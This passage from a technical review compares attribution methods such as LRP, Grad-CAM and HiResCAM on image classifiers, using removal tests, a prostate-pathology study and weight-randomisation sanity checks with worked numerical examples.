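| ResNet-50 | LRP-ε | 0.603 | 0.714 | 5.14 | 4.318 |
| ResNet-50 | LRP-γ | 0.711 | 0.822 | 4.53 | 3.935 |
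| ResNet-50 | Grad-CAM | 0.664 | 0.850 | 6.15 | 4.344 |
| ResNet-50 | Gradient | 0.481 | 0.568 | 5.91 | 5.027 |

When the test removes single pixels, Grad-CAM ranks last on both networks, below even the plain gradient. When it removes patches, Grad-CAM roughly ties with LRP-ε and does much better than the gradient. In the single-pixel test, a detailed map scatters the replaced pixels across the image, which probably disturbs the network whether or not those pixels mattered, while Grad-CAM's map removes solid blobs. The two tests also cover different parts of the curve, so patch size may not fully explain the change in ranking. LRP-γ beats Grad-CAM in both tests, so its lead is more convincing than LRP-ε's.

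All of these scores use absolute values, so in the patch test, a patch where +5 and −5 alternate ranks as high as one where every pixel is +5. This can hurt LRP-ε, which keeps more negative relevance than LRP-γ does. An ordinary Grad-CAM map is unaffected because it has no negative values.

LRP also had more room for tuning than Grad-CAM, which had only one version. These LRP settings were chosen for localisation on 50 other photographs, from 7 versions of LRP-ε and 30 of LRP-γ. Choosing by the removal tests instead improved LRP-γ's pixel-flipping score on VGG-16 from 10.07 to 7.89. On a vision transformer, ViT-B/16, LRP-ε put 0.592 of its attribution inside the outline and scored 6.88 in pixel flipping, while LRP-γ put 0.644 inside and scored 6.64. The paper has no Grad-CAM result for that network.

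### A benchmark with little LRP in it

*Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, preprint, August 2026) compares 13 methods on eight networks and 1,000 photographs. Grad-CAM was run on all eight networks, but LRP was run only on ViT-B/16, as AttnLRP, a version for transformers. The study therefore doesn't compare LRP with Grad-CAM on convolutional networks.

On that one network, Grad-CAM's peak fell inside the object's box in 93% of cases and AttnLRP's in 83%, against 61% for a random point. AttnLRP's maps were steadier when the researchers altered each image slightly, with a largest relative change of 0.926, against 1.939 for Grad-CAM. On convolutional networks, Grad-CAM seems to be steadier. In a similar test on ResNet-50, *Playing the Network Backward* reports 0.292 for Grad-CAM and 1.246 for LRP-ε. Steadiness alone doesn't show that a map is good, because a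 map that never changes gets a perfect score.

Nishankar and colleagues took the absolute value of every map and rescaled it to run from 0 to 1 by subtracting the minimum and dividing by the range. This rescaling doesn't change how the pixels rank, but it can change the share of a map's total value that falls on an object. If three pixels have the values 2, 3 and 6 and only the last is on the object, the object's share is 6/11, or about 0.55. After rescaling, the values are 0, 0.25 and 1, and the share is 0.80. Dividing by the maximum, as *Playing the Network Backward* does, would have kept the share at 0.55.

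One of their faithfulness tests replaces random sets of 224 values and correlates the change in the output with the total attribution of each set. The test hardly distinguished the methods. With only 20 sets per image, chance alone would produce correlations of about 0.2 in either direction. Using absolute values also causes a problem for signed methods, because a set full of evidence against the class gets a high total even though replacing it raises the score.

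### Prostate tissue

Krebs, Obdržálek and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Occlusion*, compared methods to find a faster way to explain a network that detects prostate cancer in microscope images. Their existing method, occlusion, covers one region after another and records the change in the output, which takes 30 to 90 minutes per slide. They tested four alternatives on 87 biopsies from 10 patients: CAM, HiResCAM, Grad-CAM++ (a variant of Grad-CAM that weights the gradients differently) and a composite LRP with the αβ rule in place of LRP-γ.

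The removal test used ROAD (remove and debias), which fills each removed pixel from its neighbours with a little noise. Between 10% and 50% of the pixels were removed. Removing pixels chosen by any of the three CAM methods lowered the network's score much faster than removing those chosen by composite LRP, and occlusion also did better than LRP. HiResCAM and Grad-CAM++ agreed best with the pathologists' outlines. HiResCAM also agreed consistently well with the occlusion maps, which an earlier study had found to mark patterns that pathologists use.

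LRP came out ahead in pixel flipping on VGG-16 but behind here, on a network built from VGG-16. The filler may be part of the reason. When a map selects scattered pixels for removal, ROAD can restore them almost perfectly from their surviving neighbours, but it can't restore the middle of a solid blob. A flat grey filler has nearly the opposite effect. The task, the LRP rules and the network's final layers also differ, so the two results don't really contradict each other.

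The network ends in global max pooling followed by a single linear layer, so each feature channel affects the score only through its highest value. HiResCAM assigns a channel's whole contribution to the location of that value, while CAM marks every location where the channel is active. Plain Grad-CAM, which wasn't among the candidates, would give the CAM map without its negative values. Suppose a channel has activations of 5, 4.9 and 0 and a weight of 1. HiResCAM returns 5, 0 and 0, which add up to the score. But if the test deletes the first location, the score falls only to 4.9 because of the second. CAM ranks the second location above the third, while HiResCAM gives both 0. This may be why HiResCAM fell behind CAM and Grad-CAM++ as more pixels were removed.

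Krebs and colleagues chose HiResCAM, which took about 0.08 seconds per image tile, compared with 0.11 for LRP and 1.06 for occlusion. Their pathologist's assessment was more mixed, as HiResCAM picked up some cancer patterns better but gave many more false positives. CAM's negative regions also showed tissue that was evidence against cancer.

### Randomising the weights

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues replaced a network's trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and compared each new map with the original. A map that hardly changes can't be showing much of what the network learned. Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed, while guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed.

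Sixt and colleagues extended the check to LRP and found that several variants also failed. Their explanation concerns the z⁺ rule, which passes relevance down in non-negative shares. Suppose each layer has two neurons, and each neuron sends 60% of its relevance to the input directly below and 40% to the other. If all the relevance starts at the first neuron, the next layers receive (0.6, 0.4), then (0.52, 0.48), then (0.504, 0.496). If it starts at the second, each pair is reversed. After five layers the two maps differ by about 0.0003 per input, so where the relevance began hardly matters. In general, after many such layers, the starting relevance can change only the overall size and sign of the map, not its pattern.

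Negative shares can prevent this. With shares of 1.5 and −0.5, the same two starting points first give (1.5, −0.5) and (−0.5, 1.5), and then (2.5, −1.5) and (−1.5, 2.5). The maps stay different, but their values keep growing, which is the same noise problem that LRP-0 has.

Sixt and colleagues measured this effect by starting the backward pass from pairs of random relevance values and comparing the directions of the results. The cosine similarity, which is 1 when directions are the same, reached at least 0.99 for z⁺, α2β1 and all the other methods they tested except LRP-0 and DeepLIFT. On VGG-16, the z⁺ maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" were almost identical.

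Composites did somewhat better on VGG-16. With LRP-0 in the fully connected layers, randomising those layers changed which regions were strong or weak, but the fine structure within each region stayed the same. This fits Rao and colleagues' finding that the upper layers determine the regions and z⁺ determines the detail within them. On ResNet-50, which has only one fully connected layer, the composites still converged.

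The CLEVR-XAI results of Arras and colleagues seem to conflict with this, because their best maps came from using z⁺ in every hidden layer, and those maps singled out the object the question was about. The question enters in the later layers, so a rule that ignored them should have marked every object. However, the z⁺ shares depend on the activations, which change with the question, so the map can follow the question even if it hardly depends on which answer is being explained. The results are therefore good evidence that z⁺ maps can depend on later layers, but weak evidence that they can distinguish two classes in the same forward pass.

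### What the similarity score measures

Binder and colleagues, most of whom also helped to develop LRP, object to using the randomisation test as a ranking. A common score is SSIM (structural similarity), which compares two maps patch by patch:

SSIM = [(2μ_A μ_B + C₁) / (μ_A² + μ_B² + C₁)] · [(2σ_AB + C₂) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C₂)]

Here μ is a patch's mean, σ² its variance, σ_AB the covariance of the two patches, and C₁ and C₂ are small constants. Identical patches score 1. If both maps are independent noise with a variance of 1 and C₂ is 0.01, the second factor is 0.01/2.01, or about 0.005. Random numbers therefore get a nearly perfect result in a test where low similarity counts as success, and noisy gradient maps benefit in the same way.

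Binder and colleagues also argue that a good map should partly survive randomisation of the upper layers. The lower layers remain intact, so a region they don't respond to stays irrelevant, and strong activations tend to stay influential. For example, suppose two equally large groups of activations are given random weights, and one group is ten times as strong as the other. If the strong group's contribution is positive, the weak group's contribution exceeds it only about 3% of the time. A ResNet preserves even more because some of its connections skip layers. When Binder and colleagues randomised one late layer of ResNet-34, the class scores stayed clearly correlated with the original ones, and the LRP map correctly changed very little.

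They conclude that the test can show whether a map responds to the weights at all, but not which of two passing methods is better, which seems right. Their case against the test also relies on removal tests, in which guided backpropagation does well. But most ImageNet photographs show one object, so a map that marks the most prominent object does well in removal tests even if it ignores the class. The argument about surviving activations also doesn't explain the cat and spaniel example, because the network there was unaltered.

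The result also depends on how signs are treated. A z⁺ map has the same sign as the class score, so randomizing the last layer can make the whole map negative. Sixt and colleagues therefore compared the original map with both the new map and its negative, and kept the higher similarity. Taking absolute values also hides sign changes at individual pixels. Binder and colleagues report that integrated gradients fails the test with absolute values but passes with signed ones.

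Grad-CAM has an advantage over LRP maps of absolute values when random weights reverse a value's sign. If a location's value goes from 3 to −3, Grad-CAM's ReLU sets the −3 to 0, so the map changes from 3 to 0. The LRP map shows 3 both times. Pooling relevance across colour channels can also hide changes. If a pixel's relevance goes from (3, −3, 0) to (−3, 3, 0), the channel sum stays at 0 and the Euclidean norm stays at 4.24.

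*Playing the Network Backward* also applies the test. It randomises every convolutional and fully connected layer and compares the rank order of absolute values before and after. A correlation near 0 means the new order has almost no relation to the original.

| Method | VGG-16 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | −0.007 | 0.020 |
| Gradient | 0.013 | 0.148 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.207 | 0.277 |
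| LRP-γ | 0.092 | 0.254 |
| LRP, α2β1 | 0.299 | 0.217 |
| LRP-ε | 0.341 | 0.250 |

Grad-CAM passes again, but LRP-ε keeps the most structure on VGG-16, even though it is close to LRP-0, which doesn't converge in Sixt and colleagues' analysis. A likely reason is that LRP-ε, like integrated gradients, multiplies by the pixel values. If two pixels have the values 0.1 and 2, the second will usually have the larger absolute relevance whatever the weights are, so part of the ranking comes from the image itself. A map can therefore stay similar even when the method doesn't ignore the later layers, and the similarity score alone can't show whether it ignores them.
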